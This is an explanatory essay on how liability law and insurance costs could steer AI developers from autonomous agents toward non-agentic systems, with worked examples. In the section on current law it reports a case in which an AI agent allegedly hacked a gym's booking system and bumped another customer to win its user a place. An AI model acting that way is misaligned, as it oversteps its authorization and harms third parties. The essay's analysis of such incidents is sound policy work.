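# Liability and insurance costs as incentives against autonomous AI agents

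## What do liability, insurance and non-agentic AI mean?

Liability is the legal responsibility to pay for harm to someone else. Under liability insurance, a company pays an insurer a regular fee, and the insurer covers some or all of what the company owes for such harm. Both put a price on risky conduct, which gives companies a reason to prevent accidents. This matters for AI because other controls are weak. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan calls the regulation that applies before release "anemic" and argues that, until that changes, the most advanced AI will be governed largely by tort law, the branch of law under which injured people sue for compensation.

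An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code or using websites, with little human direction at each step. Non-agentic AI answers questions, predicts or explains, but has no goals of its own and cannot take actions. Leading AI companies are putting much of their effort into agents. If agents result in more or larger lawsuits, the cost might make some of those companies prefer non-agentic systems.

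### Two ways to fix a security flaw

Suppose the login page of an online shop has a flaw that lets outsiders read customers' accounts. An engineer at the shop can give an AI agent a one-line instruction to fix it. The agent reads the code, writes a patch, tests it and installs it on the live site. The agent may take dozens of steps to do this, and if one of them deletes the day's orders, no person will have chosen that step.

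With a non-agentic system, the engineer describes the flaw, and the system explains where the fault lies, how an attacker could exploit it, which change would probably close it, and how likely that change is to break the checkout. The engineer then decides whether to change the code. The explanation can be wrong, and the shop can lose the same orders, but a person will have read the proposal first and made the change that caused the damage. This takes some of the engineer's time, and having a person make the change can matter a good deal in court.

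The same underlying model can do both jobs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an agent is a general-purpose model plus "scaffolding", meaning tools such as memory, a web browser and control of a computer, and the code that connects the model to them. Autonomy, meaning how much a system does without a person choosing or approving each action, therefore comes in degrees that companies set. The developer (the company that builds the model) can make the agent pause for approval before it changes the live site. The deployer (the company that uses the agent, here the shop) can require that approval or waive it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the work between developers and deployers similarly, and adds that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them.

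The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, many of them at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, have proposed Scientist AI, a very capable but non-agentic system. The physicist Anthony Aguirre's "Tool AI" is a similar proposal, though it fits that description more loosely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the range of actions open to a system), each a matter of degree. In the paper's example, someone with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but have no affordances. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and its only affordance would be giving probabilities.

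Removing the tools from an ordinary chatbot would not make it non-agentic. Developers train chatbots partly by rewarding answers that people like, and Bengio and colleagues think this can instil goals that nobody specified, with flattery as an early symptom. The core of Scientist AI is a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the predictor assigns a probability of 0.05 to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. The designers try to keep goals out in two ways. They label most text as somebody's claim and leave the predictor to estimate whether it is true, so that the system learns to explain human writing rather than imitate it. They also never reward the predictor for what happens in the world after it gives an answer.

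*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under stated assumptions, such training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The proof concerns hidden goals. It does not cover misuse or honest mistakes, which can also get a company sued. A user could even turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and having other software carry out the answers.

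Scientist AI is meant to replace agents where it can, above all in research, where it would propose hypotheses and experiments for people to test. It is also meant to help researchers find out how to build safe superintelligent AI, and to act as a guardrail on agents that companies build anyway. When an agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the guardrail blocks it if the estimate is too high. The same check applies to Scientist AI's own answers. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that it would and a 30 percent chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the system withholds the answer.

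Scientist AI would compete with agents if it were used to replace them, but using it as a guardrail would make agents safer to sell, so a company facing heavy liability could buy the guardrail and keep its agent. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate aim is a tool that attaches to existing models, and a full alternative to ChatGPT or Claude would come last, if at all. The 2026 paper sets out requirements for labeling the training text but doesn't give a finished algorithm for doing it. Companies therefore can't switch to Scientist AI today, and their practical alternative to an agent is an ordinary model with few or no tools.

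### What an injured person has to prove

Under negligence, people are liable only for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), the victim, as plaintiff, ordinarily has to prove in the United States that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the plaintiff suffered an injury the law recognizes, and that the breach caused the injury.

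An incident in Australia gives an idea of how much that requires. As Axios reported in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), a user asked an AI agent for a place in a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly broke into the booking software and bumped another customer. If that customer sued under American rules, even establishing a duty of care could be difficult. An article on the legal site Lawfare explains that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. But that general duty protects people's bodies and property. Courts are much more reluctant to extend it to purely economic losses, and a missed fitness class is barely an economic loss. Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen the duty to cover economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would.

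The customer would also need evidence of a breach, for instance that the developer never tested whether its agent would break into websites. To prove causation, the customer would have to show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that it was of a kind the defendant could reasonably have anticipated. The second requirement is particularly hard to meet when the defendant is the person who gave the agent its task. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which discusses the law in the United Kingdom, points out that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, and that its user cannot always foresee them. The requirement should become easier to meet as the ways in which agents go wrong become common knowledge.

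Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not the defendant took reasonable care. The plaintiff still has to prove injury and causation, but not that the defendant breached a duty of care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil gives the standard examples of someone who blasts with dynamite and has to pay for damage from flying rubble, and the owner of a pet tiger who has to pay for a bitten hand, however careful they were. In the online shop example, if the developer has taken every reasonable precaution and its agent still deletes a customer's orders once in ten thousand jobs, the developer owes nothing under negligence but has to pay for the harm each time under strict liability.

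Under products liability, a form of strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to show that the seller was careless, but must show that the product was defective when sold and that the defect caused the injury. Gabison and Xian (2025) explain in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that courts assessing a design defect may compare the product with existing alternative designs, which makes the assessment similar to a negligence inquiry. In principle, a plaintiff could offer a less autonomous system as the alternative. Software complicates this because it resembles a service as much as a product, and harm from a service usually leads to a negligence claim.

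A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages, which cover the loss and sometimes pain and suffering. In exceptional cases, a court adds punitive damages for especially bad conduct.

The bumped customer might sue the user who set the task, the company that customized and deployed the agent, the developer of the underlying model, or even the cloud provider that hosted it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) states the traditional division, in which manufacturers are liable for defects and users for their own negligent use. A business that delegates work to an agent may also be at fault for choosing it badly or failing to supervise it, much like an employer who hires carelessly. Claims can also reach further up the supply chain. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot that talked with an underage user, a federal court allowed products liability claims against the chatbot's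 developer and against Google, the alleged supplier of its language model. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) describes that ruling and notes that most such suits are at an early stage, with no findings yet on the merits.

After *Garcia*, developers can't safely assume that a system which only talks is free of liability. OpenAI also faces a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to harm. But a non-agentic design can shift some of the responsibility to the people who use it. If someone uses ChatGPT to draft a contract that contains errors, courts will probably hold the user liable rather than the developer, according to *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026). The engineer who installs a bad patch on a chatbot's advice is in much the same position, and so is the shop, because employers are generally liable for their staff's negligence at work.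 So a design that saves the developer money can leave its customers with more of the risk, and they may want a lower price in return.

### What a liability policy does

A company can pass part of this risk to an insurer. Under a liability policy, the insurer pays what the company owes to other people, and usually its legal costs. The company's own losses, such as the shop's lost sales, need a different kind of cover. The premium is the price of the policy, which the company pays whether or not anything goes wrong. The deductible is the first part of a loss, which the company pays itself, and the limit is the most the insurer will pay. Exclusions are clauses that name kinds of loss the policy doesn't cover.

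Suppose a software firm pays a premium of $40,000 a year for an insurance policy with a $50,000 deductible and, above that, a $2 million limit. Its AI agent corrupts a client's records, and a court awards the client $3 million. The firm pays the first $50,000, the insurer pays the next $2 million, and the firm pays the remaining $950,000. If the policy excludes losses from AI agents, the firm pays the entire $3 million.

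These terms determine whether insurance preserves or weakens the influence of liability costs on the design of AI systems. If the premium is the same for everyone, a firm that lets its agent work unattended pays no more than a firm whose staff approve every change, and neither would save on insurance by moving to a system that only explains. Such insurance can even make matters worse through moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once an insurer bears the loss. Deductibles exist partly to limit this. A premium that rose with autonomy would give the firm a reason to choose a less autonomous system. An exclusion for agents would be harsher, because the firm would bear the whole loss, at least until its money ran out.

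Faced with higher costs, the developer of the shop's agent could test it more, make it ask permission before it changes a live site, or add a guardrail. It could also stop selling the agent and offer a system that explains the flaw and leaves the repair to the engineer. Economists distinguish between how carefully a company does something and whether it does it at all. Can liability and insurance costs change which kind of system a company builds, or only how carefully it builds agents?

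## When would liability make a non-agentic design the cheaper choice?

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, the economist Steven Shavell (1980) distinguished two decisions that lead to accidents: how carefully people do something (their care level) and whether or how much they do it (their activity level). Even careful drivers sometimes hit pedestrians, and they do so more often the more they drive. The expected harm that remains after reasonable care is called residual harm. A driver who takes reasonable care doesn't pay for this harm under negligence but does under strict liability, so a trip has to be worth more to the driver than the damages it will cost on average. Both rules give people a reason to drive carefully, but only strict liability gives a careful driver a reason to drive less.

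Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, models a company that spends x on care each time it acts. An accident then happens with probability p(x) and causes harm h. The socially best level of care, x\*, minimizes x + p(x)h. Under strict liability the company pays both parts of that sum, so it chooses x\* in its own interest. Under negligence, well-informed courts require x\*. A company that spends less must pay for its accidents, which brings its total cost to at least x\* + p(x\*)h, so it does better to spend x\* and owe nothing.

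The company acts less often under strict liability than under negligence. Under negligence it continues until one more use brings in only x\*, while under strict liability it stops when one more use brings in only x\* + p(x\*)h, where p(x\*)h is the residual harm of a single use. If careful use is almost harmless, the choice of rule hardly affects how often the company acts.

Companies pass such costs on to buyers. In Shavell's example, strictly liable taxi drivers raise their fares by the expected cost of accidents, and people take fewer taxis. Strictly liable developers would likewise charge more for agents, and some customers would find it better value to get an explanation of the security flaw and pay for an hour of an engineer's time. Shavell's model allows activity to fall to zero, so its extreme case includes a developer that gives up agents for a non-agentic system.

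Courts could in principle treat too much activity as a form of carelessness. Shavell thinks they seldom do because they would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive, or how much an industry ought to produce, and they rarely know enough to do so. In Weil's example of a collision with an SUV, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to others. Weil thinks courts will probably not examine the decision to train and deploy a poorly understood AI system either.

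### The Hand formula

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York harbor and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it. Nearby tugs could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the day before and nobody noticed the leak. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability that a barge will break away (P), the loss if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, or, as economists usually read it, if the precaution costs less than the expected harm it would prevent.

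Hand put no numbers into the formula, and conceded that attendants have to go ashore sometimes ("the barge must not be the bargee's prison"). The court held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. For an AI agent, the equivalent of that attendant might be an engineer who approves risky changes, or a guardrail that blocks them. Hand did not discuss whether the flour should have traveled by barge at all.

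### Three designs compared

Suppose a developer can sell one of three products. An unguarded agent would make a profit of $100 million a year and cause expected harm of $50 million. Adding a guardrail would reduce the profit to $90 million, because it costs money to run and blocks some useful actions, but it would also reduce the expected harm to $12 million. A non-agentic system would make $60 million, because customers pay less for a product that leaves the work to them, and its wrong answers would still cause expected harm of $5 million. For now, assume that all the harm falls on outsiders and that the developer pays in full whenever it is liable.

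| Design | Profit before liability | Expected harm | Net profit, no liability | Net profit, negligence | Net profit, strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded agent | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Agent with guardrail | 90 | 12 | 90 | 90 | 78 |
| Non-agentic system | 60 | 5 | 60 | 60 | 55 |

*Invented figures, in millions of dollars a year. Courts applying negligence are assumed to require the guardrail.*

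With no liability, the developer sells the unguarded agent. Under the Hand formula, the guardrail is part of reasonable care because it costs 10 and prevents 38 of harm. A negligence rule would make a developer that leaves it out liable for the full 50, so the developer adds the guardrail and owes nothing. Switching from the guarded agent to the non-agentic system would cost another 30 and prevent only 7 more of harm, so a court following the formula wouldn't require it. Under strict liability, the developer pays 12 for harm from the guarded agent or 5 for harm from the non-agentic system, so it still does better by 23 with the guarded agent.

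Under strict liability, the non-agentic system is more profitable only if the guarded agent's expected harm exceeds 35, because the developer then nets less from the agent than the 55 it would net from the non-agentic system. Under negligence, the guarded agent is always more profitable as long as courts accept the guardrail as reasonable care, because the developer then nets 90 however much damage the agent does.

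Once the guarded agent's harm exceeds 35, switching to the non-agentic system would prevent more than 30 of harm at a cost of 30 in lost profit. Under the Hand formula, the developer would then be negligent not to switch, if a court were willing to apply the formula to the whole design. Shavell observes that the only important thing about "activity" is that courts leave it out of the standard of care. If a plaintiff could persuade a court to treat an agent's autonomy as an unreasonable design choice, negligence, like strict liability, would encourage the developer to switch.

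Recent legal writing on AI mostly points toward agents with better safeguards rather than non-agentic designs. *Operational Agency* (2026) lists the strength of a system's safeguards, its provisions for human oversight and its training constraints as evidence of whether the developer took reasonable care. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) uses reasoning much like the Hand formula to conclude that a responsible director couldn't approve an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke that authority. Developers can also use the formula to defend themselves, because the benefits customers would lose under a non-agentic design count as part of the burden of adopting it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* anticipates the argument that agents are so useful that even large risks are small by comparison.

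Courts might also demand more than a guardrail. Shavell shows that when courts can't control an activity directly, they generally do best to demand more care than they otherwise would, partly because the expense discourages the activity. Suppose courts required a person to approve every step, and this reduced the guarded agent's profit from 90 to below 60. If the agent's expected harm were only 12, the Hand formula wouldn't support that requirement, because the approvals would cost more than 30 and prevent at most 12 of harm. The requirement also wouldn't make the developer switch to the non-agentic system. Shavell notes that injurers who choose to fall short of the standard are in effect strictly liable, so the developer could sell the agent with just the guardrail, pay for the 12 of harm and net 78, which is more than the 60 from the non-agentic system. It would switch only if the guarded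 agent's harm exceeded 30, assuming it owed nothing for the non-agentic system's errors.

Under negligence, courts may also demand too little care. Shavell notes that strict liability only requires them to observe the harm, whereas negligence also requires them to determine the right level of care and what the defendant did. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, explains that this is hard with AI because it may be unclear whether an accident came from poor development or from the ordinary imperfection of a good system. If courts didn't require the guardrail as part of reasonable care, the developer would net 100 from the unguarded agent and have no reason to add it.

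### Paying for only part of the harm

Some victims won't sue, some will fail to prove their case, and some will win more than the developer can pay. Let q be the share of the harm for which the developer actually pays. Under strict liability it then nets 90 − qH from a guarded agent that causes harm H, and 60 − 5q from the non-agentic system. It prefers the non-agentic system to the guarded agent only if

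H > 30/q + 5.

If the developer pays for all of the harm, q is 1 and the threshold is still 35. If it pays for a quarter, the threshold is 125, which is more than the agent earns in a year.

Even that understates the problem, because at q = 1/4 a strictly liable developer no longer profits from adding the guardrail. With the original harm figures, it nets 87.5 from the unguarded agent and 87 from the guarded one. The non-agentic system would also be more profitable than the unguarded agent only if the unguarded agent's expected harm exceeded 165.

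The guardrail costs 10 and saves a strictly liable developer 38q, so it pays for itself only if q is above about 0.26. Negligence gives a slightly stronger incentive, because a developer who adds the guardrail avoids the whole bill of 50q, which makes it worth adding at any q above 0.2. In practice this advantage may disappear, because victims who have to prove carelessness will collect less often, which lowers q.

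The formula also covers damages that exceed the harm. If the guarded agent's harm stays at 12, a court would have to award about 4.3 times the actual harm before the developer preferred the non-agentic system. The developer would also prefer the non-agentic system under ordinary strict liability if it earned 84 instead of 60, because its profit after liability would be 79, compared with 78 for the guarded agent. Making non-agentic systems more useful to customers may therefore do more to lead developers to choose them than raising damages would.

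### Why guardrails come before replacement

Liability makes developers pay for expected harm, so autonomy raises their liability costs only to the extent that it leads to harm. A developer can owe large damages for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice and none for an agent that works unattended for a year without damaging anything. Suppose a better guardrail cuts the agent's expected harm from 12 to 4. Under strict liability, the developer would then pay less in damages for the agent than for the non-agentic system, and the agent's lead would grow from 23 to 31. Scientist AI could have this effect if used as a guardrail.

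More generally, if a cheap guardrail removes most of the harm, changing the design can't reduce it much further. Harm that guardrails can't prevent could still justify the change. Suppose that each year the guarded agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $30 billion disaster. That adds $30 million to its expected annual harm, bringing the total to $42 million, and a strictly liable developer that could pay the full damages would choose the non-agentic system. A developer with only $5 billion would count just $5 million of the added harm and keep the agent.

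Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes strict but capped liability for AI catastrophes. Trout expects that a cap far above an illustrative $200 billion would reduce developers' activity without making them more careful, and gives this as a reason to limit liability. Someone who wanted companies to build fewer agents could use the same prediction to argue against the limit.

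*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that holding people responsible for their agents deters nothing when preventing the harm would have been impracticable. Liability wouldn't make a business more careful in that case, but having to pay for accidents it can't prevent would still give it a reason to use agents for fewer jobs, or to stop using them.

Liability also affects research that could make either design safer. Shavell points out that if courts leave safety research out of the standard of care, companies under a negligence rule will invest too little in it. In the example, research that cuts the guarded agent's harm from 12 to 4 is worth 8 a year to a strictly liable developer and nothing to a careful developer under negligence. Weil concedes that developers will underinvest even under strict liability, because safety research benefits everyone and the company that pays for it captures little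 of the value. Ramakrishnan adds that the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find.

### Useful agents that developers might drop

Strict liability can also deter agents that are worth having, because developers don't capture all the benefits. Suppose the guarded agent's expected harm is 40, but its repairs to security flaws also save outsiders 20 a year by stopping attacks that would have spread to them. A strictly liable developer nets 50 from the agent and 55 from the non-agentic system, so it drops the agent. The agent was worth 70 when the benefit to outsiders is included, so society loses 15.

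An important part of Ramakrishnan's case for negligence is that it takes more account of benefits to other people. Herbosch is particularly concerned about future benefits. Developers improve AI systems by continuing to build and deploy them, but today's buyers pay only for what a system does for them now, so heavy liability could stop a technology before most of its value appears.

Weil argues that strict liability slows deployment only when expected damages approach the benefits, which is when society should want developers to be cautious. That holds if the developer and its customers receive the benefits. When much of the value goes to outsiders, as in the example above, liability can stop an agent too early. Negligence corrects for this only roughly, because a careful developer pays for none of the residual harm, whether its agent is worth 20 to outsiders or nothing. Non-agentic systems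 may benefit outsiders too, for instance through scientific discoveries, so it isn't clear that a correction should favor agents. A public subsidy for the benefit, combined with strict liability for the harm, would be more precise. Herbosch moves partway toward this by suggesting that society should bear part of the risk in some cases.

### When buyers bear the harm

The example so far assumes that all the harm falls on outsiders, but often the victim will be the buyer, like the online shop whose agent deletes its orders. The effect of liability then depends on what buyers know. According to Shavell, buyers who know each product's risk treat their expected losses as part of its price. They would pay 50 less for the unguarded agent, 12 less for the guarded one and 5 less for the non-agentic system. The developer would end up with the figures in the strict liability column even if it had no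 legal liability.

If buyers know only how risky agents are on average, a developer can't charge more for a safer one, so without liability it has no reason to add a guardrail. Either negligence or strict liability corrects this. If buyers misjudge even the average risk, only strict liability works, because it compensates them for their losses, so their guesses no longer matter. This assumes that money can make up for the loss, which it can't if someone dies. Businesses that buy AI agents probably know the average risk at best, since the products change so quickly. Their mistakes could even favor non-agentic systems. Under negligence, the non-agentic system would be the better product to sell if buyers judged it correctly but believed the guarded agent caused them more than 35 of harm, nearly three times the true figure.

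Whether liability reduces the use of agents also depends on how developers charge for them. In another of Shavell's examples, someone buys a power mower from a strictly liable manufacturer. The price includes the expected cost of accidents, but the owner pays it only once, so it gives them no reason to mow less often. A flat subscription to an AI agent creates the same problem. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models businesses that build products on a developer's AI model, and finds that fees per token (the small units of text a model processes) reduce how much these businesses use the model, while subscription fees don't. A developer that adds its liability costs to a monthly fee might lose some subscribers, but the rest would have no reason to give their agents fewer jobs.

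### When victims could have protected themselves

The shop could have kept backups, but it would have little reason to if strict liability covered every loss. Shavell therefore considers strict liability with a defense of contributory negligence, under which victims who fail to take reasonable care bear their own losses. The shop then keeps backups, but it may still connect too many systems to the agent, since the developer pays if something goes wrong. A negligence rule gives the shop a reason to limit its exposure, but leaves the developer with no reason to limit its sales.

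Shavell proves that no liability rule based on the victim's losses and the two sides' care can lead both sides to choose the right level of activity. Each would have to bear the whole loss, and a payment from one to the other can't achieve that. Negligence combined with a tax on the injurer's activity could lead both to choose the right level. For AI, the tax would be a charge for running agents, whether or not they cause harm.

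Without such a tax, the better rule depends on whose activity is more important to control. Shavell suggests that this explains why owners of wild animals are strictly liable. Keeping a tiger is unusual and dangerous, while the neighbors are going about their ordinary lives. The customer who lost a place in a fitness class was in much the same position as the neighbors. A company that gives an agent control of its accounts is in a different position, because it has chosen to take part in the risky activity and can limit what the agent does. On this reasoning, strict liability suits harm to strangers better than harm to business customers. However, courts usually reserve strict liability for uncommon activities, and AI agents are becoming common. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) argues that courts should drop that requirement.

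### When developers and deployers share control

In the example, one company makes every decision, but in practice the developer builds the guardrail and the deployer decides which tasks and permissions to give the agent. Herbosch calls the developer the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent harm most cheaply, but would hold users responsible for risks they understand, as when a doctor relies on a tool despite knowing its error rate. Shavell notes that the idea of a least-cost avoider assumes either side could prevent the accident alone. That assumption often fails for agents, because a developer can't know which of a shop's databases lack backups and the shop can't retrain the model.

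When several parties can each reduce the harm, a rule under which one of them pays nothing encourages that party to spend too little on safety. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that current law handles this problem poorly for agents. A supervisor who approves an agent's last step may be liable, while the designer of the faulty memory system that caused the error is not.

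Higher fees could in theory solve the problem, since deployers would pay more for a safer agent. Tsoy tests this in a model where one developer supplies several competing deployers, which bear the cost of accidents. The developer negotiates a fee with each deployer and may invest too little in safety, because it receives only part of the value it creates. Tsoy gets similar results when the developer is liable instead. In the three-design example, if deployers were liable for all the harm, a guardrail that cost the developer 10 would save them 38. The guardrail would be worthwhile for the developer only if it could recover at least 10 of that 38, or about 26 percent, through higher fees. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving unqualified legal advice, but not catastrophes.

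## How does current law treat harm caused by an AI agent?

Liability could push developers toward non-agentic designs if courts made them pay for residual harm or treated building an autonomous agent as careless in itself. Whether courts do either depends largely on the kind of claim the injured person brings. Four kinds of claim under American law might apply to an AI agent: negligence, defective design, an employer's liability for its workers (applied by analogy), and strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. The Australian booking case is a useful test of these claims because the agent did something plainly wrong that no person had asked for.

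*AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot* (Sharma, 2026) describes an agent used by an employee of an Australian AI company. The employee ran OpenClaw, a program that people install themselves to let a model act on their behalf, with Anthropic's Claude as the model. The agent found a flaw in the gym's booking software, reserved classes months earlier than the software was supposed to allow, and took another person off a waiting list. If this had happened in the United States, and the gym had spent $10,000 investigating the break-in and repairing its records, the gym might have sued the user, the maker of the agent software or the developer of the model.

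The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, may be hard to apply because it covers people who knowingly access a computer without authorization, and neither the user nor the developer knew what the agent was doing. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, expects it to be "pretty hard" to attribute an agent's intentions to the company behind it (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*).

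Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose a general way around this problem. Courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and would hold the people who build and use it to objective standards, which don't depend on anyone's state of mind. Legal tests often consider a person's state of mind in order to protect liberty. For example, someone who could be punished for an innocent mistake about what they are allowed to say might say nothing. Software has no liberty to protect, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give its owners the benefit of such tests. They also argue that people shouldn't owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a human assistant with an AI one.

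The choice of objective standard, though, matters a lot for the design of AI systems. Ayres and Balkin allow for negligence, strict liability, or the especially high duty a trustee owes a client, depending on what the law would demand of a human in the same role.

### Negligence

It is doubtful that negligence law covers the gym's repair bill, because courts are reluctant to award damages for purely economic losses. Even if it does, the gym has to prove that somebody was careless. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that accountability will depend on what companies knew while developing their models and what guardrails they had. The best evidence against the developer would be an internal test in which the model broke into a website after ordinary methods failed.

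Without evidence like that, the gym would struggle. Weil thinks plaintiffs have to point to a well-established precaution that the developer didn't take and that would have prevented the injury. In one of his examples, OpenAI runs all the standard tests on a new model, and someone then gets around the model's safeguards and uses it for a huge internet scam. OpenAI would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios in August 2026 that negligence is harder to prove while the norms of reasonable AI safety practice are still emerging. He still expects negligence law to push companies toward better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

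Courts can sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself. The law professor Anat Lior gave Axios the example of an autonomous car that runs a red light, where a court might find fault without examining the car's software. A booking agent that breaks into the gym's booking system looks similar. But the inference is more useful when one company controls the whole product. Here the fault could lie in the model's training, the agent software's permissions or the user's instructions, and the break-in alone doesn't show which.

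The gym also has to prove that more care would have prevented the break-in. Courts normally require this to be more likely than not, so the gym would get nothing if it can show only that proper testing would have had a 40 percent chance of catching the behavior. Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule from medical malpractice, under which a patient who lost a chance of recovery receives that share of the damages. The gym would then get 40 percent of its loss, or $4,000, and a careless developer would pay something even when no single victim could prove that the carelessness caused the harm.

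Weil expects courts not to ask whether it was reasonable to give the system autonomy in the first place, just as they don't ask whether a driver needed to make the trip. He is probably right about the decision to sell agents at all. But a company grants autonomy through separate permissions to run code against other people's servers, change other customers' records, and keep working while the user is away. A court could treat withholding any one of these permissions as an ordinary precaution, without passing judgment on agents in general.

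Ayres and Balkin want the law to go further and cover people's "choices to use AI in the first place", but their own example is more modest. For chatbots that defame people, they would require developers to choose training material carefully, filter harmful output, test the system, keep it up to date and warn users. A developer could do all of this and still sell the chatbot. The same approach would take away some of an agent's dangerous permissions, but would probably fall well short of requiring developers to build a non-agentic system instead.

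The user might also be liable if courts follow Herbosch and hold users responsible for risks they understand. An employee of an AI company presumably understands those risks better than most gym members do, but asking for a place in a fitness class is not reckless.

### Defective design

A products liability claim concerns the product rather than its makers' conduct. The gym could allege a manufacturing defect, a missing warning or a defective design. Liability for manufacturing defects is strict, but these are flaws that make one unit differ from what the company meant to build, such as a faulty sensor. Herbosch says courts usually treat a harmful output as a matter of design, but argues that developers should instead be strictly liable for poor training data.

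That change would help the gym if bad data had caused the break-in. It would help less if the developer had trained the model to be persistent, and the model had been persistent with the booking system. Such a model behaves much as its developer trained it to, so the complaint is still about the design.

A claim based on a missing warning is even weaker here, because the gym would never have seen a warning addressed to the agent's user. Ayres and Balkin add that a warning doesn't excuse a carelessly designed product.

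Many courts judge design defects by the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law published in 1998. Under it, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The gym would have to propose a better design and show that it would have prevented at least some of the harm.

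### Is a non-agentic system an alternative design or a different product?

The gym could propose several designs, each with less autonomy than the one before. The agent could ask the user before changing anything that belongs to someone else. It could book only through the buttons an ordinary customer sees, with no ability to run code. It could find the class and leave the user to press "Book". Or the developer could have sold a system that only answers questions, which could tell the user when booking opens but could not visit the site.

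Courts have often refused to compare a product with a different kind of product. In *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk* (1974), a passenger hurt in a Volkswagen microbus argued that the van should have protected its occupants as well as an ordinary car did. The federal appeals court rejected the comparison because buyers chose the van for the extra room its shape gave people and cargo. The Supreme Court of Alabama was stricter in *Hosford v. BRK Brands* (2016), which concerned a smoke alarm with one type of sensor. The family of a child who died in a fire proposed an alarm with two types as a safer design, but the court held that this was a different product.

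A developer would use these cases to argue that people buy an agent to get work done, and that a system that leaves the work to them is a different product. This argument is fairly convincing in the booking case, because an explanation of how to book is of little use to someone who wants a place in a class that fills up within minutes.

The gym has a better reply than the family in *Hosford* did, because the same model can power both products, and some developers already let customers choose how much autonomy to allow. Yao (2026) notes in *Acting with AI* that Anthropic's Claude Code can require approval before it edits files, runs commands or contacts a network, and that OpenAI's Codex has similar controls. It is hard to argue that switching approvals on turns an agent into a different product. The gym's argument weakens as the proposed design loses functions, and it is weakest for Scientist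 AI, which would require different training and which nobody sells yet.

Even if a court accepted a non-agentic system as an alternative design, the gym would still have to show that it was a reasonable one. In the earlier comparison of three designs, that depends on which one the developer sold. If it sold the unguarded agent, switching to the non-agentic system would have cost $40 million in profit and prevented $45 million of harm, so the gym could win with that comparison. But it could win more easily by proposing the guardrail, which prevents nearly as much harm for a quarter of the cost. If the developer had already added the guardrail, switching to the non-agentic system would cost more than the harm it prevented, and the gym would lose. A developer that loses a case over an unguarded agent can therefore protect itself by adding a guardrail, without giving up the agent.

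The *Restatement* leaves narrow room for liability without proof of an alternative design when a product is very dangerous and has very little use, such as an exploding cigar. It mostly leaves legislatures to decide whether to allow whole categories of popular but risky products, such as alcohol and firearms. Agents that businesses use every day are closer to this second group.

### An employer's liability, applied by analogy

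An employer has to pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. Lawyers call this rule respondeat superior. The injured person has to prove that the wrongdoer was an employee and committed a legal wrong within the scope of the job. Whether the wrongdoer counts as an employee depends mainly on whether the employer controlled how the work was done as well as its goal.

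An AI agent can't commit a legal wrong, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. Ayres and Balkin would hold the agent to the standard for a human and make the person it works for liable. If an agent broke into a booking system to get its user a place, the user would pay, because a human assistant who did the same would have committed a wrong. The user would be liable even if using an agent was sensible and they had taken care, so they would have a reason to hand over fewer tasks.

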